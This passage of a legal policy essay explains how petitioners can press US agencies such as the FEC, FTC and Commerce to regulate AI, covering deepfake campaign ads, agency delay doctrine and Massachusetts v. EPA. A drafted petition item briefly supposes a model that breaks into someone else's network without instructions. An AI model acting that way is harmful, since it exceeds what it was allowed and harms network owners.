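Cooksey also pointed to several bills in Congress that would ban deceptive AI content in campaigns or let the FEC write rules on it. He took them as evidence that the FEC did not already have this power. This argument is weaker, because at least two of the bills would have applied to everyone, not only to candidates and their agents, and so would have changed the law even if the FEC already had this power.

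The two sides also disagreed about free speech. Cooksey expected a court to apply strict scrutiny, its most demanding test, to a rule that singled out AI content in campaign ads. He thought the rule would probably fail because less restrictive alternatives existed. Public Citizen replied that the First Amendment does not protect fraud, and that a victim cannot easily answer a deepfake with more speech because voters trust what they think they have seen.

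Even the broad reading would have left a large gap because, as Public Citizen conceded, the first ban does not apply to outside groups. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, the Republican political action committee Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for an ad campaign with a deepfake of the Democrat James Talarico singing a parody song, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). The rule Public Citizen requested would not have covered an independent committee's ad.

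### What the FEC decided in 2024

The commissioners voted on September 19, 2024, fourteen months after the second petition and less than seven weeks before the presidential election. *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC's official answer, states that the agency has discretion over whether to open a rulemaking, and that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers fraud committed with AI. The FEC would therefore apply the statute to particular technologies case by case and would not start a rulemaking "at this time".

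In that notice, the FEC officially declined to act for the time being, without claiming that it lacked the power. Cooksey's own statement, however, gave four grounds for declining: the lack of clear authority, the lack of technical expertise, the limited use of AI in campaigns so far, and the First Amendment. He thought each was sufficient but called the lack of authority the primary one. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* inferred from the discussion at the meeting that most commissioners believed they could not issue broader AI rules without new legislation.

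The commissioners mostly doubted their power to issue broader rules, but the refusal they issued rests on discretion. Whatever their motive, this made the refusal harder to attack in court. A petitioner should therefore rely on the official ground of a denial, not on what individual commissioners say at the meeting.

The FEC adopted an interpretive rule (a statement of how an agency reads existing law) instead of a regulation. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported a 5-1 vote, with Weintraub opposed.

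The FEC's interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), makes clear that using AI is no defense. A candidate who clones a voice to pose as a rival's campaign is in the same position as one who forges a signature. But the FEC described the legal question as whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate, which largely repeats the statute and which both sides could accept. It did not decide the disputed question of whether a candidate breaks the law by posting a fake video of a rival under the candidate's own name. It also wrote that the rule does not bind the FEC or the public and creates no rights or duties.

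Weintraub accepted that the statute limited the FEC, but thought the agency could still have explained how to recognize a misrepresentation, when a disclaimer cures one, and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law. She also believed the FEC could have had a rule in place before the election if it had moved faster. In *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, two other Democrats, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), defended the result as a bipartisan step that gave candidates clarity. They called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped Congress would do more. In Public Citizen's *FEC’s Spineless ‘Compromise’ Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable*, the group's president had already accused the FEC of preparing to "punt on a simple request".

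Weintraub seems to have had the stronger argument. In June 2026 the law firm Wiley told political advertisers in a client alert, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), that federal law "does not yet regulate these kinds of ads". One firm's summary is limited evidence, but it suggests that the interpretive rule gave advertisers little reason for caution.

Meanwhile, the FCC tried to use its own statute. In the summer of 2024, it proposed that television and radio broadcasters announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content, and presented this as a complement to the FEC's work. The proposal relied on the FCC's power over broadcasters, so the dispute about "fraudulent misrepresentation" did not affect it, but it would not have covered ads that ran only online. In a letter that June, the FEC's chair, Cooksey (2024), who doubted his own agency's power, urged caution when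 regulating political speech and asked the FCC to stay within its legal authority.

### The FEC without a quorum

Two years after promising to handle AI case by case, the FEC had too few members to decide any cases. By October 2026 it was down to two, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the* (2026). It needs at least four for a quorum. Without one, it cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce campaign finance law, as Garrett (2025) explained for the Congressional Research Service. The law stays in effect, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases.

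In July 2026, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC and three other agencies to coordinate against AI risks to the midterm elections, including chatbots that give voters wrong answers (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). Their letter was not a petition for rulemaking, but the FEC could not have granted one anyway, because it had only two commissioners and needed four. Suing over the delay would not help much either, since the two commissioners could not carry out a court's order on their own.

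In 2023, Dickerson told petitioners to go to Congress, where members of both parties began trying that year to legislate on AI in political ads. House members later introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would require a disclaimer on political ads that use AI-generated images, audio or video. The bill went to committee.

### The Federal Trade Commission: power without appetite

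The FTC has a much broader statute than the FEC, and its leaders have mostly not denied that the statute covers AI companies, but they say they don't want to write AI rules. In January 2026 Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told a privacy conference that "there's no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules. Coyer (2026) reported in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* that Mufarrige expected fewer rules in general than under President Biden.

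Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, took a similar position before a Senate committee in April. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he called broad early regulation of AI, such as the European Union's AI Act, "a recipe for killing innovation". He said the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), submitted for the same hearing, described the agency as "a cop on the beat" focused on enforcing the law.

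Ferguson also agreed with the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, that the FTC should not go beyond its enforcement mandate. That hints at a legal limit, but he objected mainly on policy grounds, so these statements count as refusals to use a power. They were also general remarks, not answers to a petition. If the FTC denied a petition by saying only that it did not want AI rules, the denial would closely resemble the letter that the D.C. Circuit rejected in *Thrivent*.

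The FTC's treatment of Rytr comes closer to giving up a power. In 2024 Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, accepted a consent order, a binding settlement with the FTC, that barred it from offering AI services likely to help users write false or misleading product reviews. In December 2025 the FTC reopened the order and set it aside. Coyer reported that the FTC cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, under which agencies are to roll back rules and decisions that hinder AI innovation.

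The 2024 order mattered beyond Rytr because it held a toolmaker responsible for what its customers might do. The FTC would need much the same theory to act against a developer whose model helps criminals. It could still revive that theory against another company, but has shown that it does not currently want to.

The FTC has been more active on children. In September 2025 it voted 3-0 to use its section 6(b) study power to demand information about companion chatbots from Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies make money from users' attention, how they develop characters, and how they test for harm "before and after deployment".

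That last question resembles what the Commerce Department wanted to ask frontier developers in 2024, although the FTC was asking about harm to children and teenagers, not about hacking or weapons. The results were still not public nine months after the orders went out. In June, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported that Ferguson expected the study to inform Congress and the FTC's enforcement. He signaled that the FTC would be cautious at first.

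Anyone can still petition the FTC for an AI rule and have the request put on the public record. In January 2026 the FTC published a petition from Andrew Gonzalez for a rule on disclosing AI systems used for "commercial profiling and price manipulation". The Federal Register notice shows that eight comments arrived by the February 23 deadline, compared with more than 2,000 at the FEC. The FTC wrote that it would not consider the merits until the comment period ended and that publication "does not affect the legal status of the petition", so publication only acknowledges the request. The FTC's reluctance to regulate AI has exceptions. In July 2026, for example, it proposed a statement on AI accuracy, which matters mainly for state laws.

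### How the White House shapes the answer

In 2023 and 2024, FEC commissioners disagreed in public about what their statute meant. President Trump's executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (February 2025) has since made such disagreement much harder. Under the order, the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General are "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch. Officials may not advance a contrary reading in a regulation, in guidance or in court without permission from the President or written permission from the Attorney General.

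The order also covers agencies that Congress designed to be independent. They must send significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them, and Trump added the FEC to this requirement by name. The White House budget office can adjust their funds to match the President's policies and, where the law allows, stop them from spending on a particular activity. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

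A petitioner who asks one of these agencies for an important AI rule now has to persuade the White House as well. If the Attorney General has concluded that a statute does not cover AI models, the agency's staff cannot use that statute to grant the petition, even if they believe it does cover them. Any refusal the agency then issues on that ground will reflect the administration's legal position.

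In a second order from the same month, *Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's Department of Government Efficiency* (2025), Trump added a presumption against stretching old statutes by directing agencies to concentrate their enforcement on regulations "squarely authorized" by statute. Most readings that extend a statute from the 1930s or 1950s to frontier models would need an argument to meet that standard.

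These orders do not always favor refusal. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the government already has "tremendous" regulatory power over AI companies. An agency that denied having this power would be contradicting the president, whose legal opinions are supposed to control its staff. The remark is probably too vague to count as an opinion on any particular statute, but quoting it would not hurt a petition. A president who wanted more oversight could also have the Attorney General interpret the statutes broadly, and agencies would have to follow that interpretation.

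The President can also replace the officials who sign these refusals. In March 2025, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quoted their termination letters, in which he called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities". The FTC's statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

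Slaughter sued, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6-3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit on removal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue on behalf of the United States are all executive and so belong under the President's control.

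The decision directly covers only the FTC, but dozens of other commissions have similar protections against removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes these as "on precarious legal footing". On the same day, the Court upheld the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also fired Democratic members of other agencies, including one that protects the public from unsafe products such as toys.

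The loss of dissent may matter to petitioners as much as the loss of votes. Weintraub knew the statute well, and her 2024 statement gave Public Citizen a list of points the FEC had left open. An FTC commissioner could now be fired for doing the same for an AI petition.

Presidential control explains the FTC's recent conduct, particularly the Rytr decision, better than it explains the FEC's refusal. In Rytr, the FTC cited the President's plan. The FEC turned down Public Citizen before either of the 2025 orders, and doubts about its power came from both parties.

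The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. But the FEC already needs a quorum, and its experience shows that a president who cannot control such an agency can still leave its seats empty, which prevents it from granting any petition.

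## Petitioning for a rule and forcing an answer

A court can force a federal agency to answer a written request about AI only if the agency has a legal duty to reply. A petition for a rule usually creates that duty. The petitioner is writing both for the agency's staff and for a judge who may read the petition years later.

Walters (2019) concluded that rulemaking petitions are "rarely transformative". The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, reported in 2014 that most petitions come from sophisticated stakeholders.

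### What to put in a petition

The APA sets no format for a petition, and agencies differ in what they require. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA requires four copies and a signature, while the SEC asks for little more than the text of the proposed rule. In 2014, the Administrative Conference found that few agencies had official procedures for petitions and that some staff did not know their own agency's procedures. Petitioners should include everything the agency needs at the start, since it may never ask for what is missing.

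The petitioner should first choose the agency whose statute most closely fits the harm, even if another agency seems friendlier, because an agency can only grant what its statute allows. A petitioner can also file separate petitions with several agencies.

The petition should then quote the exact words that let the agency write the rule, rather than rely on the statute's opening statements of purpose. In the Ninth Circuit's *In re A Community Voice* (2017), a case about lead paint, the dissenting judge would have ruled against the petitioners largely because they relied on Congress's goals, while the operative sentence provided only that EPA's regulations "may be amended".

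The petition should include a draft rule with definitions, thresholds and dates. If it only asks for "action on AI safety", the agency can reply that it is already holding meetings on the subject.

Evidence of harm belongs in the petition too, because a court reviewing the agency's decision will normally consider only the material the agency had when it decided. The agency's own past findings are the most useful evidence, since its lawyers can hardly dispute them. Petitioners should also explain how the harm affects them, because the Attorney General's 1947 manual on the APA says an agency may limit the right to petition to people whose interests the rule would affect. The same facts will help establish standing later.

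A petitioner should explain why the agency has the power to act before anyone disputes it. If officials then deny the petition for lack of power, they will have to address that argument. Public Citizen included such an argument in its second petition to the FEC, which got further than its first.

### An interpretation, a reporting duty or a safety standard

The APA defines a "rule" broadly enough to include an agency's interpretation of existing law, so a petitioner can request one. An interpretation is the easiest request to grant, because the agency can issue it without taking public comments, but it also achieves the least. The FEC wrote that its 2024 interpretation bound nobody, and since *Loper Bright* courts owe such interpretations no deference. Requesting one makes most sense when the petitioner wants the agency to say whether it has a power at all, because the agency cannot easily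 answer that question by citing staff shortages.

A binding safety standard, such as a rule that no developer may deploy a model until it has passed specified tests, would achieve the most. A valid rule of this kind binds people and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, 2026). But the agency would need a statute that lets it set conditions on deployment, and it would have to decide which tests show that a model is safe. Developers would almost certainly sue. An agency that wanted to deny a petition for such a rule would therefore have plenty of reasons to cite.

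A reporting duty also binds developers, but it requires much less statutory authority because officials need only the power to collect information, which several existing laws provide. The reports could supply the evidence for a later petition for a safety standard. The drawback is that a developer could carry on after reporting alarming test results.

A reporting duty seems the best request for a first petition on frontier models, with an interpretation as a fallback. The APA requires notice when an agency denies a request "in whole or in part", so an agency that grants only the fallback still has to explain why it refused the reporting duty.

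### A petition to Commerce

Commerce's abandoned proposal from 2024 gives a petitioner most of a draft. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have amended the bureau's rules on industrial surveys, adding a new section 702.7, according to Mondaq. A petition based on it could run like this:

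1. The petitioner asks BIS to adopt section 702.7 as proposed, with the same computing thresholds and quarterly reports. The petitioner adds one new duty, to report within 72 hours if a model breaks into someone else's network without instructions.
2. For legal authority, the petitioner cites section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that BIS also relied on President Biden's executive order. That order is gone, so the Act has to be enough by itself.
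3. The evidence has to concern the defense industry, so the petitioner quotes BIS's own argument from 2024 about military suppliers that depend on these models. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 suggests that the models are not reliable enough for that. The June 2026 export order shows that the government already treats the most capable models as a security matter.
4. Commerce is likely to object that section 705 is for one-time surveys. The petitioner replies that the section contains no such limit and that, by BIS's own estimate, the rule would affect very few companies.
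5. As a fallback, the petitioner asks for a single mandatory survey like the one in January 2024, and for a written statement of whether Commerce believes section 705 covers frontier developers.
6. The petitioner requests an answer within 12 months. The Administrative Conference has recommended that agencies commit to answering within a stated period, and offered 6, 12 and 18 months as examples.

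Commerce may be free to ignore a petition, which is the weakest point of this route. The Defense Production Act's exemption from the APA covers both the right to petition and the duty to answer within a reasonable time. The petitioner could argue that the exemption applies only to regulations Commerce has issued, so Commerce must still respond to a request for a new one. The wording allows that reading, but a judge might find it strange that Congress would exempt Commerce from the APA when it writes a rule but not when it declines to write one.

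The exception for military and foreign affairs functions could cause similar trouble. The Administrative Conference has said that petitions on exempt subjects may be beneficial, but this is only advice. The petitioner also needs Congress to keep extending the Act.

A petition to Commerce is still worth filing because the department's reply might be useful, but someone who needs an enforceable answer should also petition an agency without this exemption, such as the FTC. The FTC could consider a narrower rule, for example one requiring developers to keep records that support their safety claims to consumers.

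### When the agency does not answer

Petitioners told the Administrative Conference that it can be hard even to learn the status of a petition. It makes sense to ask for a docket number, write for an update every few months, and keep the replies, because the agency's promises may later become evidence. A member of Congress can also ask for an update.

The leading case on delay is the D.C. Circuit's *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*. In July 1979, consumer groups asked the FCC to decide whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. The FCC took comments until the end of the year and then did nothing for almost five years. When a congressman asked about the delay in 1981, officials said they expected a staff recommendation that fall. In 1984 they expected one that summer, but neither recommendation appeared.

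Once in court, the FCC promised to decide the matter by November 30, 1984, and a related dispute by the following June. The judges accepted the promises and issued no order, but kept the case open until the FCC acted. They never decided whether the delay had been unreasonable.

*TRAC* also held that if a statute sends an agency's final decisions directly to an appeals court, a suit over delay must go there too. Otherwise, the petitioner starts in a district court. The Defense Production Act doesn't appear to have such a provision, so a suit against Commerce would probably begin in a district court.

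### What a court can compel

The petitioner has to ask the court to order a specific action that the law requires. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage public land in Utah. A statute required the bureau to manage certain areas "so as not to impair" their suitability for preservation as wilderness. The Supreme Court agreed that this goal was mandatory, but unanimously rejected the suit because Congress had left the bureau to decide how to achieve it. Justice Scalia reasoned that judges would otherwise end up supervising the bureau's daily work.

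Under *Norton*, a plaintiff can sue over inaction only if the agency "failed to take a discrete agency action that it is required to take". Scalia's example was a 1996 law that gave the FCC six months to write regulations on connecting telephone networks. If the FCC had missed the deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue regulations promptly, but could not have told it what to put in them.

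A suit to make Commerce "protect the public from dangerous AI" would therefore fail at once. A suit for an order to adopt section 702.7 would fail too, because section 705 leaves the president to decide what information to collect. A petitioner can sue for an answer to a particular petition, filed on a particular date, if the agency has a duty to answer it. In *In re Nat. Res. Def. Council Inc* (2020), the Ninth Circuit applied the APA's general duty to resolve petitions "within a reasonable time" to a request that EPA cancel a pesticide's registration, and found that EPA's delay justified mandamus.

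### The six TRAC factors, applied to Commerce

If the agency owes an answer, the court asks whether it has taken too long. Most federal appeals courts decide this using the six *TRAC* factors or similar ones, according to *Agency Delay and the Courts* (Gavoor and Platt, 2025). Suppose a judge has rejected Commerce's argument about the exemption, and Commerce has said nothing about the petition for three years.

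1. The time an agency takes must satisfy a "rule of reason". The Ninth Circuit calls this the most important factor. The D.C. Circuit has called a delay of more than six years "egregious", but the Ninth Circuit refused to step in after two to three years in a 1997 dispute over mining claims, so three years is a gray area. The petitioner's best argument is how quickly BIS worked the first time. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) traces the proposal to an executive order of October 2023, less than eleven months earlier. BIS should not need three years to decide whether to revive a rule it has already drafted.
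2. Congress may have provided a timetable or some other sign of the speed it expected. Section 705 contains neither, so this factor does nothing for the petitioner.
3. Courts tolerate less delay when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation. Bioweapons and attacks on hospital networks certainly concern health and welfare. But Commerce would answer that section 705 is about industrial capacity and that a reporting rule protects nobody directly. The petitioner would need strong evidence to win this point, preferably from the government itself.
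4. The court considers what the agency would have to put aside in order to move faster. This is probably Commerce's best factor. BIS also runs export controls, and few judges would want to take its staff off national security work. The petitioner can point out that deciding on a petition takes much less time than writing a rule.
5. The court also looks at who suffers from the delay and how badly. Gavoor and Platt note that judges often merge this factor with the one on health. AI petitioners can add that information about a model loses much of its value once the developer has replaced it. In the mining case, the company lost partly because it had no evidence of real harm, so a hospital that had suffered an AI-assisted attack would make a better plaintiff than a think tank.
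6. The court doesn't have to find any impropriety. The petitioner need not prove that the White House told Commerce to sit on the petition, although proof of that would help.

Commerce would probably win a suit over a three-year delay. After six years, the petitioner would have the better case unless Commerce could show it had done real work on the question. These forecasts are uncertain because a 2014 report to the Administrative Conference, cited by Gavoor and Platt, found that courts had held delays as short as five months unlawful and delays as long as ten years lawful.

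### What petitioners have won by suing

Gavoor and Platt counted 103 published appeals court opinions on delay claims under the APA from 1992 to 2022. Plaintiffs usually lost. But the count excludes settlements and cases in which the agency answered after the plaintiff sued, which are wins for a petitioner who only wants an answer.

Two petitions on nanotechnology show how this works, and they closely parallel AI because the petitioners wanted agencies to apply old statutes to a new technology. In 2006, the International Center for Technology Assessment, an advocacy group, and its allies asked the FDA to regulate products that contain engineered nanomaterials, which are particles small enough to behave differently from the same substance in bulk. The groups sued in December 2011. The FDA answered in April 2012, declining to write new regulations and offering draft guidance instead.

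In 2008, the same group led a petition asking EPA to regulate products containing nanosilver (tiny silver particles that kill germs) as pesticides. The petitioners sued in December 2014, and EPA answered by March 2015. It agreed that products sold to kill microbes counted as pesticides, but rejected much of the rest of the petition. In both cases, the agency let more than five years pass, then responded within months of being sued, without a court order.

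This is a reason to sue earlier than the court opinions suggest. An early suit may fail, as both of Thrivent's requests for mandamus did, but the SEC answered Thrivent while the second request was pending. An early loss can also strengthen a later suit. In 2005, the D.C. Circuit dismissed a telephone company's first request for an order against the FCC but invited the company to return after significant further delay. The court later granted the order (D.C. Circuit, 2008) and warned that it would strike down the FCC's rules the day after the deadline if the FCC had still not explained their legal basis.

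Even a court-ordered deadline can slip. In a suit over a petition to limit PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) in food, a federal court gave the FDA until December 31, 2025 to respond. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Seeks More Time to Decide if it Will Limit PFAS* (2025) reported that the FDA asked for six more months on the day of the deadline, partly because the petitioners had changed their request. Petitioners therefore have reason to avoid revising a request while an agency's response is pending.

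*A Community Voice* is the best result in this group, because the court ordered a rule and not just an answer. In August 2009, environmental and health groups petitioned EPA to lower its limits for lead dust in older buildings, from 40 to 10 micrograms per square foot on floors and from 250 to 100 on window sills. EPA granted the petition that October without promising a particular limit or date. It did some research but had not written to the groups again by the time they went to court in August 2016. EPA then estimated that it might finish a rule in 2023, and argued that it had met its duty by starting work on one.

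The Ninth Circuit ruled for the groups, 2-1, on December 27, 2017. The majority held that the APA requires an agency to conclude a matter, not just start it. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the courts forever by granting petitions and doing nothing. The court gave EPA 90 days after the decision became final to propose a rule, and one more year to finish it.

EPA issued the rule in 2019, and the groups challenged it. In *A Community Voice v. USEPA* (2021), almost twelve years after the petition, the Ninth Circuit sent the rule back to the agency but left it in force.

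The petitioners in the lead case also had advantages that an AI petitioner would lack. Congress had passed a law on exactly their subject, and EPA did not dispute the science. Yeatman notes in *9th Circuit Split Decision Supercharges APA §§ 553(e), 555(b)* that EPA's letter granting the petition acknowledged that the limits "may not be sufficiently protective". The dissenting judge still thought that EPA had promised only to "begin an appropriate proceeding" and had kept its word. A petitioner who receives a letter like that should immediately ask the agency whether the proceeding will be a rulemaking.

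An agency forced to answer a petition may also deny it. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit ordered EPA to act on an eight-year-old petition to ban the pesticide chlorpyrifos. EPA eventually complied by denying the petition. The denial still helped the petitioners because it gave them a decision they could challenge.

Some petitioners lose even when the danger is serious. In *Oil Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union v. Zegeer*, a union and a Public Citizen research group wanted stricter limits on miners' exposure to the radioactive products of radon gas. The Mine Safety and Health Administration found the problem "exceedingly complex" and the available studies inadequate. It spent years gathering information and never formally responded to the petition. The petitioners sued in March 1984, and on August 2, 1985, the D.C. Circuit held that the delay was not unreasonable. An agency asked to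 regulate frontier AI models could also say that the problem is complex and the available studies are inadequate.

### Why a deadline would help

A petitioner's chances improve if Congress has set a deadline. In the Fourth and Tenth Circuits, which cover states from Maryland to South Carolina and from Kansas to Utah, a court must order an agency to act once it has missed a statutory deadline, whatever its reasons. Most other circuits treat a missed deadline as one factor among several, and the Eighth Circuit has worried about "becoming the ultimate monitor of congressionally set deadlines". Even in those circuits, a deadline gives the judge a date from which to measure the delay.

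Agencies can miss deadlines by years. In October 1992, Congress gave EPA 18 months to write its first lead dust limits, and EPA finished in January 2001. But a petitioner with a deadline can sue the day after it passes, without guessing how many years of delay a court will consider too many.

Congress has set deadlines for answering petitions in a few statutes. The Interior Department has 90 days, where practicable, to make a first finding on a petition to protect an endangered species. The federal truck safety agency has 180 days to respond after it posts a summary of a petition. The powers most relevant to frontier models have no such deadlines, because Congress wrote them for other purposes and mostly left their use to the president's discretion. Agencies therefore only have to answer AI petitions within "a reasonable time", which courts judge using the six factors.

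An agency could set its own deadline. A target on a website would not be enforceable, but under *Norton* a court can enforce duties set by regulations with the force of law. If the FTC adopted a binding rule that it would answer every petition within a year, a petitioner could enforce that deadline in court. The APA lets anyone petition for such a rule, although the FTC would have no deadline for answering that petition either.

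## Challenging a denied petition in court

An agency's denial of a petition is a final decision that the petitioner can challenge in court. How closely judges examine it depends mainly on the reason the agency gave.

Courts defer heavily to an agency that denies a petition for reasons of policy or resources. In *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ambro (2025) wrote for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court based in Philadelphia, that judges review these denials "at the most deferential end of the arbitrary and capricious spectrum". An agency's choice of what to regulate depends on its budget, staff, competence and competing policies, which judges are badly placed to weigh.

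Ambro illustrated the point with a 1983 case about car safety. The federal highway safety agency had required airbags or automatic seatbelts in some new cars, then rescinded the rule, and the Supreme Court found the rescission arbitrary. Ambro thought the agency would probably have won if it had instead denied a petition for the same rule. No agency has a safety standard for frontier models that it could rescind, so courts will nearly always apply the more lenient review to an agency's refusal to regulate AI.

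Courts defer much less to an agency that denies a petition because it says it lacks the power to act. What a statute covers is a question of law, which judges have decided for themselves since *Loper Bright*. Ambro named a "plain error of law" as one of the few grounds for overturning a denial. Another is a fundamental change in the facts the agency relied on.

When an agency denies a petition both for lack of authority and on policy grounds, a court can uphold the denial on the policy grounds without deciding whether the agency has the authority. The appeals court did this in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, before the Supreme Court ruled for the petitioners.

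### The petition on greenhouse gases

Nineteen private organizations asked EPA on October 20, 1999, to limit greenhouse gas emissions from new motor vehicles, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). They included Public Citizen, which later filed the deepfake petitions, and the International Center for Technology Assessment, which later led the petitions on nanotechnology.

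The groups relied on section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act. Under that section EPA "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in the EPA administrator's judgment, contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The groups could also quote EPA's own lawyers. In 1998 the agency's general counsel had written that EPA had authority to regulate carbon dioxide, and his successor had repeated this to a congressional committee two weeks before the groups filed their petition.

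EPA waited 15 months to ask for public comments and received more than 50,000. In September 2003, under a new president, it denied the petition on two grounds.

EPA's first ground was that it lacked the power, because climate change was too important for Congress to have covered it with general words. Congress knew about the problem when it last overhauled the Act in 1990, but rejected binding limits and called for more research. It had also written a detailed program for the ozone layer, another global problem. EPA cited a 2000 decision in which the Supreme Court stopped the FDA from regulating tobacco. Finally, it argued that the only practical way to cut a car's carbon dioxide emissions was to improve its fuel economy, and Congress had assigned fuel economy regulation to the Department of Transportation.

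An agency could reuse much of this argument to deny an AI petition. Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills without passing a general safety law, and Cooksey has already cited pending bills as evidence that the FEC lacks power over deepfakes.

EPA's second ground was that it would not regulate even if it could. It quoted a National Research Council report's statement that a causal link between greenhouse gases and warming "cannot be unequivocally established", although the same report had concluded that human activities were causing temperatures to rise. EPA also called limits on vehicles a "piecemeal approach" that would conflict with the president's program of voluntary cuts and research. It added that such limits might weaken his position in negotiations with developing countries.

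The D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in 2005. Judge Randolph assumed without deciding that EPA had the power, and accepted its policy reasons. Judge Sentelle thought the petitioners had no standing but joined the result. Judge Tatel dissented and would have rejected both of EPA's grounds. More than five years after they filed, the petitioners still had no ruling on whether the Act covered greenhouse gases.

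### What the Supreme Court decided in 2007

The Supreme Court reversed on April 2, 2007, by 5 votes to 4. The majority found that Massachusetts had standing and that EPA had power over carbon dioxide, because Congress had defined an air pollutant to include "any" physical or chemical substance that enters the outdoor air. The majority did not think that later bills and research programs could change the meaning of those words, or that the Transportation Department's work on fuel economy excused EPA from its own duty to protect public health.

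The majority also rejected EPA's policy reasons for declining to regulate, which is more surprising because courts usually defer to agencies on such matters. Congress had told EPA to regulate if the agency judged that a pollutant endangers health or welfare. EPA could therefore decline only if it found that greenhouse gases do not contribute to climate change, or gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they do. If the science was too uncertain for any judgment, EPA had to say so. Instead it had offered "a laundry list of reasons not to regulate", including diplomacy and voluntary programs, which have no bearing on whether a gas is dangerous.

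The Supreme Court required EPA to give reasons based on the statute whether it chose to act or not, but did not order it to regulate. The D.C. Circuit then vacated the denial in a short judgment, *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), and sent the matter back to EPA, which left the 1999 petition pending again.

Agencies now cite *Massachusetts* in their own defense, as the SEC did when it denied Coinbase's petition. They can do so because the Court also acknowledged that agencies have broad discretion over how to use their staff and money. The Court rejected EPA's policy reasons because Congress had used the word "shall" and asked for a specific judgment. The main statutes that might reach frontier models aren't written this way. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, for example, lets the president choose what information to collect. A court would have trouble telling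 Commerce that diplomacy or voluntary safety commitments were irrelevant to that choice.

### The endangerment finding and its repeal

EPA made the judgment on December 7, 2009, more than ten years after the petition and in the first year of another presidency. It found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that vehicle emissions contribute to the danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA calculated that American vehicles had produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2005 and about 23 percent of the country's. The judgment, known as the "endangerment finding," obliged EPA to regulate, and it issued the first standards for cars and light trucks in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011.

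On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the finding and repealed all vehicle standards based on it. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on February 18 and took effect on April 20.

EPA justified the repeal mainly by arguing that it lacked the power to regulate. In 2025 it had proposed a scientific argument as an alternative ground, but it dropped that argument from the final rule, although the administrator still had "concerns" about the 2009 analysis. The 2007 ruling had settled that greenhouse gases fit the definition of "air pollutant", so EPA turned to other words in section 202(a)(1), including "air pollution", "cause" and "contribute". It now reads the section as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation Vulnerabilities in and Implications of EPAs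 Endangerment Finding Rescission* (2026) calls this a "new textual and contextual reading". EPA also said that the major questions doctrine supports its view.

EPA also argued that the standards were futile. According to its modeling, even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the effect on global temperature and sea level would be within the margin of error of the measurements. The Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in 2007, but only in deciding whether Massachusetts could sue.

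EPA has changed its official position on whether it has power over these gases three times in 28 years, from yes to no, back to yes, and back to no. That inconsistency should make its latest reading less persuasive to judges, though they could still agree with it on its merits.

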